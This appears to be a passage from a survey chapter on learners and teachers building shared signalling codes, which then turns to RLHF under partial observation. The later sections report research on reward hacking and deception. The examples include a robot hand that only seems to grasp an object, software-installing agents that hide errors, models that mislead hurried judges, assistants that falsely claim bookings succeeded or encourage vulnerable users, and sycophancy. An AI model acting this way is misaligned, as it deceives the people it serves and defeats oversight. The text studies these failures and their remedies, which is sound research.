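Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues (2014), in *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans*, ruled out signs of that sort by letting the teacher communicate only through buttons. In their co-construction game, two people sit in separate rooms. The architect (the teacher) has a picture of a flat structure made of toy blocks. The builder (the learner) has 12 blocks, some of which may not belong to the structure. The architect watches an overhead view of the builder's table on a screen and has ten buttons. Each button makes an abstract symbol appear on the builder's screen, but the architect doesn't know which one. Neither player sees a score, and the game ends when the builder decides the structure is finished.

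The 22 participants played in 11 pairs. Some pairs played again with the roles swapped, which gave 17 rounds to analyse. The participants thought they would never succeed, but 13 rounds ended with the right structure. Rounds lasted from 7 to 45 minutes, with an average of 18.

For the first four minutes of one successful round, the architect kept changing what the buttons meant, and the builder's guesses never matched. The architect then pressed all the buttons at once, apparently to ask for a fresh start, and from then on used one button for "yes" and one for "no". The builder paused, confused, and did not fully understand the new code until 12 minutes into the round. After 19 minutes the architect pressed all the buttons again, this time to signal that the structure was complete. The builder understood, even though the signal had meant something else earlier.

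Across all the rounds, the players considered nine kinds of meaning, including colours, sizes, locations and instructions such as "invert", but agreed on very few. In successful rounds the builder understood 3.6 signals on average, mostly "yes", "no" and "finished", with "start over" when the pair needed it. In failed rounds the builder understood 1.3 on average.

### How the learner's proposals give "yes" a meaning

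The builder's way of offering blocks went closely with the outcome.

| How the builder offered blocks | Rounds | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, joining each correct block at once | 12 | 11 |
| One at a time, finding all the correct blocks before joining any | 2 | 2 |
| Several at a time, with no apparent system | 3 | 0 |

If the builder puts one block on the table and a symbol appears, the symbol probably means either that the block belongs or that it doesn't. With three blocks on the table, "yes" might mean that all three belong, that at least one does, or that the colour is right. There are eight possible combinations of which blocks belong. "All three" leaves one of these and "at least one" leaves seven, so a builder who doesn't know which the architect means has learned little.

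Joining blocks can also help show which symbol means "yes". A builder who only sorts blocks faces the same tie between opposite meanings as the robot in the corridor. But when the builder joins blocks, a block usually fits onto the structure in many places and only one is right, so the symbol that follows most attempts is probably "no".

Only one builder who offered single blocks lost, and he had almost finished. He had put a block in the wrong place early on, and the architect waited until the rest was complete before trying to correct it with a new signal. The builder took the signal to mean "finished" and ended the game.

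*Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction* (Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues, 2016) gives a general account of how a familiar sequence of turns helps a learner. In an example taken from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, a mother reads a picture book with her son. She points to a picture, he looks, she asks what it is, he tries to answer, and she says "Yes, it's a pineapple." The sequence hardly changes from page to page, so the boy knows when the new word will come and that it will name the thing in the picture. The recurring sequence is called a pragmatic frame, or interaction frame, and the place in it that holds the new information is called the slot. A builder who offers one block and waits also creates a slot, because both players then know what the next signal will be about.

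The 2016 review examined 15 studies in which people taught robots and concluded that designers usually fix the frame in advance. In one study, a person guided a robot's arm to teach it to feed a doll with a spoon. The experimenter signalled when each demonstration began and ended, and the robot's program already specified that the plate and the doll's mouth mattered. People, by contrast, have many frames and can develop new ones together.

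The players in the co-construction game also had frames to draw on. In every round, both players considered that some signals might mean "yes" or "no". They mainly had to agree on which buttons meant each and what each verdict was about, so they didn't have to invent the whole code. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that people try out familiar frames and choose the one that best fits what has happened so far.

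The study was a pilot. Its participants were students and staff at one research institute, 19 of the 22 were men, and some of the 17 rounds involved the same people in swapped roles. The experimenters learned what the signals meant from the players' remarks during the game, and speaking aloud may have made the players more systematic. If strategy had made no difference, the chance that all three builders without a system would be among the four failures was about 0.6%, but that figure treats the rounds as independent. Builders may also become more systematic because they have started to understand the signals. Two of the successful builders began by offering several blocks at a time and changed their approach later.

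### The Architect-Builder Problem

Barde and colleagues turned the game into a problem for two programs, with three constraints:

1. The builder receives no reward and has no list of possible tasks.
2. The architect can only send messages. It cannot act in the environment or give demonstrations.
3. The messages have no agreed meaning, and the builder has no list of possible meanings.

At each step, the architect sees the state $s$ and sends a message $m$ with probability $\pi_A(m \mid s)$. The builder sees both and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_B(a \mid s,m)$. The environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_E(s' \mid s,a)$, and only the architect receives the reward $r(s,a)$.

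The two programs face different decision problems. For the architect, sending a message is an action, and its effect depends on what the builder does in response:

$$P_A(s' \mid s,m) = \sum_a \pi_B(a \mid s,m)\,P_E(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r_A(s,m) = \sum_a \pi_B(a \mid s,m)\,r(s,a)$$

In the corridor, suppose the robot is in cell 3, the target is cell 4, and one of the messages makes the robot step right to cell 4 with probability 0.7 and left to cell 2 with probability 0.3. Sending that message then has an expected reward of 0.7. To calculate this, the architect has to estimate $\pi_B$, which describes how the builder responds to each message.

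For the builder, the message is part of the state, and the next message depends on the architect:

$$P_B(s',m' \mid s,m,a) = \pi_A(m' \mid s')\,P_E(s' \mid s,a)$$

The builder receives no reward, so it cannot use ordinary reinforcement learning. Each program's problem also changes whenever the other learns. For example, the builder may start responding differently to a message just after the architect has learned what that message does.

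### Guiding and imitating in turns

Architect-Builder Iterated Guiding (ABIG), the method Barde and colleagues propose, deals with the second difficulty by letting only one program learn at a time. It repeats two interaction frames:

1. **The modelling frame.** The builder's policy stays fixed. The architect sends random messages, records how the builder responds in each state, and trains a network to predict the responses.
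2. **The guiding frame.** The architect's way of choosing messages stays fixed. It uses its model of the builder to send the messages that should earn the most reward, and the builder records what it sees, hears and does. At the end, the builder resets its network and trains it to reproduce the recorded actions.

The architect chooses its messages with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures. Starting from the current state, it picks a message, samples a response from its model of the builder, and works out the next state. When the simulation reaches a new situation, a hand-written rule estimates how much reward an ideal builder could still earn from there. The planner halves this estimate because the real builder may not do what the architect wants. It repeats the process many times, focusing on promising messages while still trying ones it has explored less,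 and then sends the best message.

The builder's training step looks odd, since a learner that copies itself has no obvious reason to improve. Barde and colleagues justify it by shared intent, the assumption that both programs want the same thing. If $G_A$ is the architect's expected total reward and $G_B$ is the builder's, then

$$G_B = G_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The builder cannot calculate this total, but if the architect has chosen its messages to maximise the total, the builder can treat whatever it did under that guidance as a demonstration of good behaviour. Unlike the tangram-playing model described earlier, which repeated only the selections that had earned approval, this builder repeats everything, mistakes included, because it cannot tell which actions were mistakes. Any improvement therefore has to come from the architect's choice of messages.

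### Two messages and two actions

Barde and colleagues show how this works in a task with a single state, where action $a_1$ loses and action $a_2$ wins. The architect can send message $m_1$ or $m_2$, and the builder initially prefers $a_1$ whichever message it receives.

Suppose the learner chooses $a_2$ with probability 0.30 after $m_1$ and 0.20 after $m_2$. Each guiding frame has 100 rounds. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.5, which squares the two action probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, making the more likely action even more likely. The table shows one possible sequence of events.

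| Guiding frame | $P(a_2 \mid m_1)$ before | $P(a_2 \mid m_2)$ before | Message sent | Wins in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | $m_1$ | 16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | $m_2$ | 44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | $m_1$ | 56 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | $m_1$ | 62 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | $m_1$ | 73 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.50 | $m_1$ | 88 |

The architect first sends $m_1$, the less bad of the two messages. The builder then retrains from scratch on rounds that contain only $m_1$, so it forgets what it learned about $m_2$, and its probability of taking the losing action after $m_2$ returns to 0.50. The architect switches to $m_2$, but the builder happens to favour the losing action, so the architect switches back to $m_1$, which the builder has by then forgotten. This time the builder happens to favour the winning action, and the architect keeps sending $m_1$. Each round of imitation then strengthens the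 association between $m_1$ and the winning action.

Forgetting returns the unused message to 0.50, so the architect can switch to it if the message in use falls below 0.50. If the message in use rises above 0.50, the architect keeps it. Bad associations therefore disappear, and good ones strengthen until they are nearly certain.

If the architect instead sent both messages at random, the builder would never forget either of them. From the same starting point, the chance of winning after $m_1$ would typically fall from 0.30 to 0.16 and then to 0.03. In Barde and colleagues' 100 runs from unfavourable initial preferences, guided pairs always succeeded, while only 3 of the pairs trained on random messages did. When the builder's initial preferences were favourable, both kinds of pair succeeded every time.

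Barde and colleagues call a builder controllable if it responds predictably to each message and responds differently to different messages. The builder in the small example has only the first property. One message comes to mean "do $a_2$", and the other ends up meaning nothing because the architect never needs it. In a larger task, the right action depends on the state, so several messages have to acquire different meanings.

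### A code for steering

The main tests took place in BuildWorld, a grid of five by six cells with three blocks. The builder had six actions, which let it move, pick up blocks with a gripper, or do nothing. The four training tasks were to grasp any block, place a block in a given cell, arrange all the blocks in a horizontal line, and arrange them all in a vertical line. The architect had 18 messages and received a reward only when the task was complete.

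Across 10 runs with different random starting points, guided pairs succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even on the harder tasks. In the main control condition, the architect ignored the goal during training and sent random messages. At the test it knew the goal and also received an exact copy of the builder's policy, which architects in guided pairs had to estimate. These control pairs still succeeded 77% of the time on grasping, but did far worse on placing and building lines. Imitation alone can therefore make a builder predictable enough for an easy task, but the harder tasks require guidance during training.

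Two further controls used builders that never learned. One chose its actions with fixed random probabilities, and even an architect that knew these probabilities did no better with it than with a builder acting at random. The other always took the same action for a given message and state, but also failed because its responses didn't include all the actions the architect needed.

Having more messages to choose from helped. If each message initially triggered one of the six actions at random, any given action would have no message 33% of the time with six messages, but only 4% of the time with 18. A program can use a large vocabulary as easily as a small one, but a person would have to remember it.

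Pairs could also use their code for tasks they had never practised. Those trained only on placing blocks succeeded more than 85% of the time on the other tasks. In a larger test with six blocks, a six-by-six grid and 72 messages, pairs succeeded 96% of the time at placing blocks and then 85% of the time at building shapes from all six.

The builder had not learned to build these shapes, though. During training, its actions depended increasingly on the messages and less on the state. Once each message reliably produces an action, an architect that knows how to build a new shape can steer the builder through it, so the builder has nothing new to learn. This is close to the control by proxy described at the beginning, except that the pair first had to work out what the messages meant. This also means the builder still needs a message at every step.

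### Why people say "yes" and the programs say "do this"

The artificial pairs developed a different kind of code from the people who inspired them. The Flowers team at Inria, which conducted both studies, compares the human code to the children's game of hot and cold, in which feedback comes after each move. The artificial architect suggests an action beforehand. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) notes that artificial learners in communication experiments often behave differently from people. Here, differences between the two set-ups could account for much of the contrast.

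| | Human pairs | Artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Signals available | 10 buttons | 18 messages in the main tests |
| What the builder can do | Choose among 12 blocks and join them in many places | Take one of six actions |
| When the architect can signal | At any time | Once before every action |
| What the builder can use | Everything it remembers from the game | The current state and message |
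| Cost of a signal | A little time and attention | None |
| What the code came to express | "Yes", "no", "finished" | Which action to take next |

The builder's lack of memory makes verdicts hard to use. Suppose the robot in the corridor is in cell 2 and receives a message meaning "wrong". If it has just come from cell 3, it should go right, and if it has come from cell 1, it should go left. A builder that sees only its current cell and the message cannot tell these cases apart. Barde and colleagues suggest that memory could let pairs develop feedback on past actions. Memory alone may not be enough, since a builder that copies all its guided behaviour will also copy the step that was judged wrong.

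Timing also matters. A human builder can put a block on the table and wait for a verdict before continuing, so a wrong choice wastes only a few seconds. In the artificial version, a message comes before every action, whether or not the builder has proposed anything, which suits instructions better than verdicts.

A code of instructions also needs enough signals. A human architect would need twelve buttons to have one for each block, and would still have no way to show where the block goes. "Yes" and "no" work for any block in any position. Vollmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Griffiths and others in which learners had to move objects left or right and shake them in one of two directions. The tutors had six buttons and often used them for instructions such as "place" and "shake" as well as for "yes" and "no". This fits the idea that people give instructions when a few signals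 can cover the possible actions.

Finally, the artificial architect incurs no penalty for sending messages, so it has no incentive to communicate less. Barde and colleagues propose penalizing each message to see whether the pair develops signals with broader meanings. They didn't test this, or a builder with memory, so the experiments don't establish how much each difference contributes.

### What the artificial architect knows and what it costs

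The architect has an exact model of the environment and the reward. Barde and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the human architects also knew how blocks fit together. But the artificial architect can calculate the result of any action exactly, and its planner also relies on a hand-written estimate of how well an ideal builder would do from any position. A person who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen knows the result she wants but can't predict every movement that leads to it.

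A person could not supply this much data either. Each cycle of modelling and guiding uses 600 episodes of up to 40 steps, or as many as 24,000 messages. Half of these are random messages that the architect sends to learn how the builder responds. At one message per second, a single cycle would take more than six and a half hours. On the placing task, it took about 25 cycles for the messages to influence the builder's actions more than the state did. That would be about a week of nonstop signalling for a person, whereas the human pairs needed 18 minutes.

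The comparison isn't quite fair, since the people had years of experience teaching and being taught, while the programs started with untrained networks. It shows that shared intent and turn-taking are enough for a code to emerge between programs, but these don't explain how people develop one so quickly. The human builders had a habit of offering one block and waiting, which seems to have helped a lot, and ABIG has no equivalent.

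### When messages have a price

Later work has tested artificial pairs that benefit from shorter messages. It follows a human experiment by McCarthy and others, in which architects instructed builders in ordinary language over repeated rounds. The architects first described where every block should go, but later introduced names for recurring shapes, such as an L. In *Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the architect receives more reward for using fewer messages and can introduce new ones. However, the builder understands every new message immediately, so the pair doesn't have to work out what it means.

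Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024), in *PACE*, made the builder learn. Their architect begins with two terms, one for a horizontal block and one for a vertical block, and describes each scene with a list of terms, which they call a program. From time to time it adds a term for a combination that occurs often. It then has to choose between a long description that the builder understands and a shorter one that it may not. The architect keeps a score $Q(a_i)$ between 0 and 1 for how reliably the builder understands each term, and values a program $p$ at

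$$Q(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{|p|} \gamma\,Q(a_i), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

If the builder understands the old terms perfectly, a description made of ten old terms scores $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. A description made of four old terms and one new one scores $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$ times the score of the new term. The architect therefore prefers the shorter description only once the builder understands the new term about 95% of the time. Until then, it uses the new term only when it picks a description at random, which it does in one round in ten. These random picks give the builder a chance to learn the term.

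Over 16 runs, the average description shrank from about 10 terms to 4.9. An architect that always chose the shortest description reduced the length further, but accuracy dropped sharply each time it introduced a term and eventually stopped recovering. The pair kept terms partly based on how useful they were. They kept one for a tower of two upright blocks and dropped one for an H lying on its side, a shape more than 20 times rarer in the scenes.

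These results suggest that penalizing messages leads to broader instructions, but they don't show whether it would lead to verdicts, because the architect in *PACE* can only describe what to build. The builder also has an easier task than the one in the Architect-Builder Problem. During training, the algorithm compares the builder's result with the correct next state and adjusts both the builder and the architect's messages to reduce the error. A human teacher couldn't adjust her signals this way, and a builder with access to the correct result doesn't need to infer what the architect wants.

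Penalizing messages may also make the code harder for others to follow. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models develop efficient conventions in repeated games if training rewards both success and brevity. The paper itself examines how hard such conventions are for outsiders to interpret. Vollmer and colleagues noticed a similar problem with people, in that someone who had not watched a pair develop its code could not take over and finish the structure without special instructions.

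### People in the architect's place

Most systems that put a person in the architect's place, or simulate one, use words whose meanings are already settled. In *Human-guided Collaborative Problem Solving* (2022), a human architect instructs an artificial builder by chat, can tell it to undo a step, and can name a finished structure so that the builder can use it in later ones. The pair can add words this way, but it starts with known words for colours, directions and eight simple shapes. *BAP v2* (2025) uses dialogues from the Minecraft building task mentioned earlier, in which people play both parts. With a full language available, architects do both of the things that separated the human and artificial pairs, giving instructions beforehand and commenting afterwards, as in "too much overlap unfortunately".

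Recent work still mostly assumes a shared language. In *CRAFT* (2026), language models direct a builder that cannot see the target, and the builder chooses from moves that a program has checked against the target. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), a teacher can define unfamiliar terms, interrupt the assembly and decide when to accept the result, but the system starts with a lexicon and a knowledge base.

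In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) let people and a language model reshape a language together. They taught 45 participants made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. Thirty then played a naming game in pairs, and the other 15 played with Llama 3 70B, believing it was a person. One player named a picture, and the other had to pick it out from among three others. Both kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably, and the vocabularies of mixed pairs resembled those of human pairs more than those of pairs of language models. A person and a program can therefore adapt a code to each other. But the players started from the same taught words and took turns as speaker, and the program's instructions included a record of whether each earlier attempt had succeeded, which the builder in the Architect-Builder Problem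 does not receive.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, come closer to that problem with a human teacher. Their user cannot act directly and sends commands, such as hand gestures, to an interface that acts for her. The interface doesn't know what the commands mean, which task she has in mind or whether she is satisfied. Meanwhile, she adapts her commands to what the interface does. If $x_t$ is her command and $s_t$ the state, the interface tries to maximise the mutual information between the command and the change that follows:

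$$I\big(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})\big) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first term measures how varied her commands are. The second measures how uncertain someone would be about a command after seeing only what changed. The score is high if she uses many different commands and each has a recognisable effect. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive, and argue that the score rewards this. However, if every command has a distinct effect, the second term is 0 even for a keyboard with its keys scrambled. The evidence that the score tracks intuitiveness therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

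The score predicted how well people performed with existing interfaces in four of five datasets, though only moderately. Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to move a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by a random angle. In under 30 minutes, the interface found settings that let them reach the target faster than random settings did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which reverses every movement. This is the same tie between opposite meanings seen earlier, and the person resolved it by learning to push the mouse the other way.

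In a harder test, the first author used hand gestures to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. After 200 episodes he could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed. The interface had only eight adjustable numbers, and it learned to translate commands into thruster movements without learning anything about landing. Reddy and colleagues' method finds a code that leaves nearly all the decisions to the user, whereas in the code the human pairs worked out, the builder made decisions too.

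To use the method, a designer also has to know beforehand whether the user means "do this now" or "end up there", because the interface cannot work out from the commands alone how far ahead they apply. In data from an earlier study, an assistant kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands. When the researchers compared each command with the next state, the interface's score fell as the players did better. When they compared it with the state at the end of the episode instead, the score rose as the players did better.

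## When the teacher sees or understands only part of what happened

The methods described so far mostly assume that a teacher who knows the goal can tell whether the learner reached it. The teacher in the corridor can, because she watches every step. But someone who asks a program to install software or summarise a long report rarely watches all of its work and may not understand the parts she does see, so her approval depends on what she believes happened.

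A teacher may miss part of what happened for three reasons. She may not see the behaviour, for example when a program works in the background. She may see it but be unable to assess it, like someone who cannot program looking at code. Or she may need an hour to assess it but have only three minutes. Showing her more of the behaviour would help only in the first case.

### When hidden failures win approval

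Suppose a learner has to install a program, and the teacher can see only the log, a list of messages about the installation. Policy A succeeds 80% of the time, and its failures produce error messages. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time but suppresses the error messages. If the teacher approves whenever the log shows no errors, she approves A 80% of the time and B 100% of the time. A learner that maximises approval therefore chooses B, which fails twice as often as A.

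More verdicts wouldn't help, because the teacher's mistakes aren't random. If she could see every failure but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, she would still approve A more often than B, 74% of the time compared with 58%.

Suspecting that a clean log may hide a failure isn't enough either. Suppose the teacher knows both policies' success rates but can't tell which policy produced a given log. If the two policies are equally common, a clean log comes from a successful run with probability $1.4/1.8 \approx 0.78$. If she rates each clean log 0.78 and each log showing an error 0, B still averages higher than A, 0.78 to 0.62, because its logs are always clean.

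This problem appeared early in work on RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

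Showing the teacher more works only if the designer has noticed what she is missing. It can also take too much work, in which case she could inspect a random sample. In the installation example, she would have to test the program after more than half of the clean logs for A to earn more approval than B. Penalizing concealment reduces the number of checks needed. If approval counts as 1, a visible error as 0 and a concealed failure as −4, checking just over 10% of clean logs is enough. Both figures assume that a check always reveals the truth.

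### A teacher who judges by her beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this kind of teacher. She makes observations $o$, but several courses of events $s$ could have produced them, and she gives each one a probability $B(s \mid o)$. If $G(s)$ is the true return, the total reward by her own standards, she values what she saw at

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

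Her preferences then follow the usual RLHF formula, with this expected return in place of the true one.

A standard algorithm assumes that she saw everything. When the course of events fully determines what she sees, the algorithm learns the apparent return, which is the value she puts on her view of each episode. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which she overestimates its episodes and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them, then

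$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The trusting teacher from the installation example overestimates policy B's return by 0.4, so it appears to be 1 when it is actually 0.6. She correctly judges policy A's return to be 0.8.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that earns the highest true return. In **deceptive inflation**, the policy increases both the teacher's overestimate and its own apparent return. In **overjustification**, it reduces her underestimate but earns less true return. Neither definition requires the learner to intend anything.

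They prove that if training on approval selects a worse policy over the best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. By the equation, a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must have a larger $E^+ - E^-$. So compared with the best policy, either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

Overjustification gives the teacher more accurate beliefs, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work in detail. The student could explain that work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next.

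They illustrate both failures with a program that installs software. In one example, the program can hide the errors from installing CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the teacher can't tell whether the program hid a failure or never tried. Unless she thinks concealment is likely enough, she prefers silence to an error message, and the program learns to hide its errors. In the other, a successful installation of NumPy, a mathematics library, produces no message by default. If the teacher is too suspicious, she takes the silence to mean that the program skipped the installation, and the program learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. Making the teacher more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other.

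### Modelling what the teacher could see

If the learner knows what the teacher believes happened, it can apply her verdict to the behaviour she believes she saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea using the robot hand. When a person approves because she thinks the hand has grasped a ball, the learner can conclude that she wants the ball grasped, and can reward real grasps from then on.

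Lang and colleagues work out when this is enough to recover the goal. The teacher's choices depend only on $BG$, so they would stay the same if the return changed by any $G'$ for which $BG' = 0$. Only changes that rewards for individual states could produce matter, so the changes that the teacher's choices cannot rule out form the set $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ converts rewards for states into returns for whole episodes. If this set contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. Otherwise, some uncertainty about the return remains however many comparisons the teacher makes.

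The CUDA example leaves this kind of uncertainty. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide errors. If the teacher considers the two cases equally likely when she sees that log, she would make the same choices whether both kinds of success were worth 10, or success was worth 0 with errors visible and 20 with errors hidden. A learner that settled on the second set of values would keep hiding errors, even if it modeled her beliefs perfectly. In the NumPy example, her choices do determine the return.

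Lang and colleagues used a simulated teacher to test the idea on two versions of each example. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, while a learner with the correct model of the teacher's beliefs chose the best policy in three. In one of those three, according to the theory, the teacher's choices weren't enough to identify the best policy, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

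Outside a simulation, no one can give the learner an exact list of the teacher's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided her choices would determine the return if the model were exact. But people don't form beliefs about every line of a long log, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a theoretical paper, represents a belief by how strongly a person thinks certain features were present.

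The learner may also need to know what the teacher thinks of its abilities. She might prefer the start of a risky route because she expects the learner to complete it flawlessly, but that preference is bad guidance for a learner that can't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

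### Persuasive answers and hurried judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human judges under time pressure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Judges had the passage but only three minutes, and reading all of it would take about 15. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The 35 reading judges and 10 programming judges earned more for correct verdicts.

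The researchers compared two small models, one for reading and one for programming, each with itself before and after RLHF. For reading, they used one reward model based on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

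| Training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges were putting in at least as much effort, since they used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

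Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original experiment used ordinary RLHF. They found that in the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, and the answering model received an extract too short to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. Because the answering model could not learn to be right, it could earn more reward only by being more persuasive.

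They reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also mattered.

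Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect in programming. Wen's team replies there that shortened inputs are common in RL software. The team left the passage out of the reward model's input on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

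According to this reply, the reward model is an extreme case of a teacher who sees only part of what happened. The experiment still shows that training against such a teacher can produce answers that mislead real people. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers when the learner and reward model have the information they need.

A second model that criticises the answer, a debate between models, or extra test cases could help the judges. This assumes that the aid reveals errors the judge would miss. Wen and colleagues didn't test these aids, and they point out that most earlier studies hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' version did little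 better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF.

### Users who can't see that a booking failed

Paid judges usually have some time to check an answer, while users of a chat assistant may click a thumbs-up straight away. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

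The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Filtering helped more in some other tasks. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

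In another task, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and some gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged them to give in. These users could see the whole answer but approved of something that would harm them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, so average results can miss harm to a few people.

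Later work supports the broader finding that approval can rise as honesty falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. In the study's shopping task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make a model more likely to agree uncritically.

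*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, also describes a case from a deployed system, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they consider feedback from paid judges importantly different. One possible reason, given by Williams and colleagues, is that the model usually knows nothing about the judge, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. The controlled experiments mostly used small models released in 2023 and 2024, so their figures don't show how often current systems behave this way.

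### Judging after the consequences

If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution and she buys it, she will be satisfied with the advice until she switches the television on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest asking her to rate the advice after that. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would make it harder to tell which part of the advice led to her rating, so their method has a language model simulate the outcome before a judge rates the conversation.

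The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. It can run without access to the chatbot's side of the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises. Errors in the simulation may still teach the chatbot something wrong, but they don't give it a reason to mislead the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A language model gave all the ratings. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants had to ask the chatbot about the products' features, which it knew. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

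| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The study is the best evidence here that a remedy works for real people, but the task suits the remedy well, because buyers soon learn whether the product has the right feature. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much else, so the simulation would have to predict far more. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for such complex cases.

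### Asking the learner to report its own failures

The learner sometimes knows about a failure that the teacher can't see. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which a model gives its answer and then a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting misconduct never lowers the reward for the answer.

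In the installation example, suppose the learner admitted more than half of B's hidden failures and the teacher withheld approval each time. She would then approve of A more often than B, but the learner would earn more approval by staying silent. The separation in OpenAI's method removes that incentive, but it also means that a confession doesn't stop a misleading answer from earning approval.

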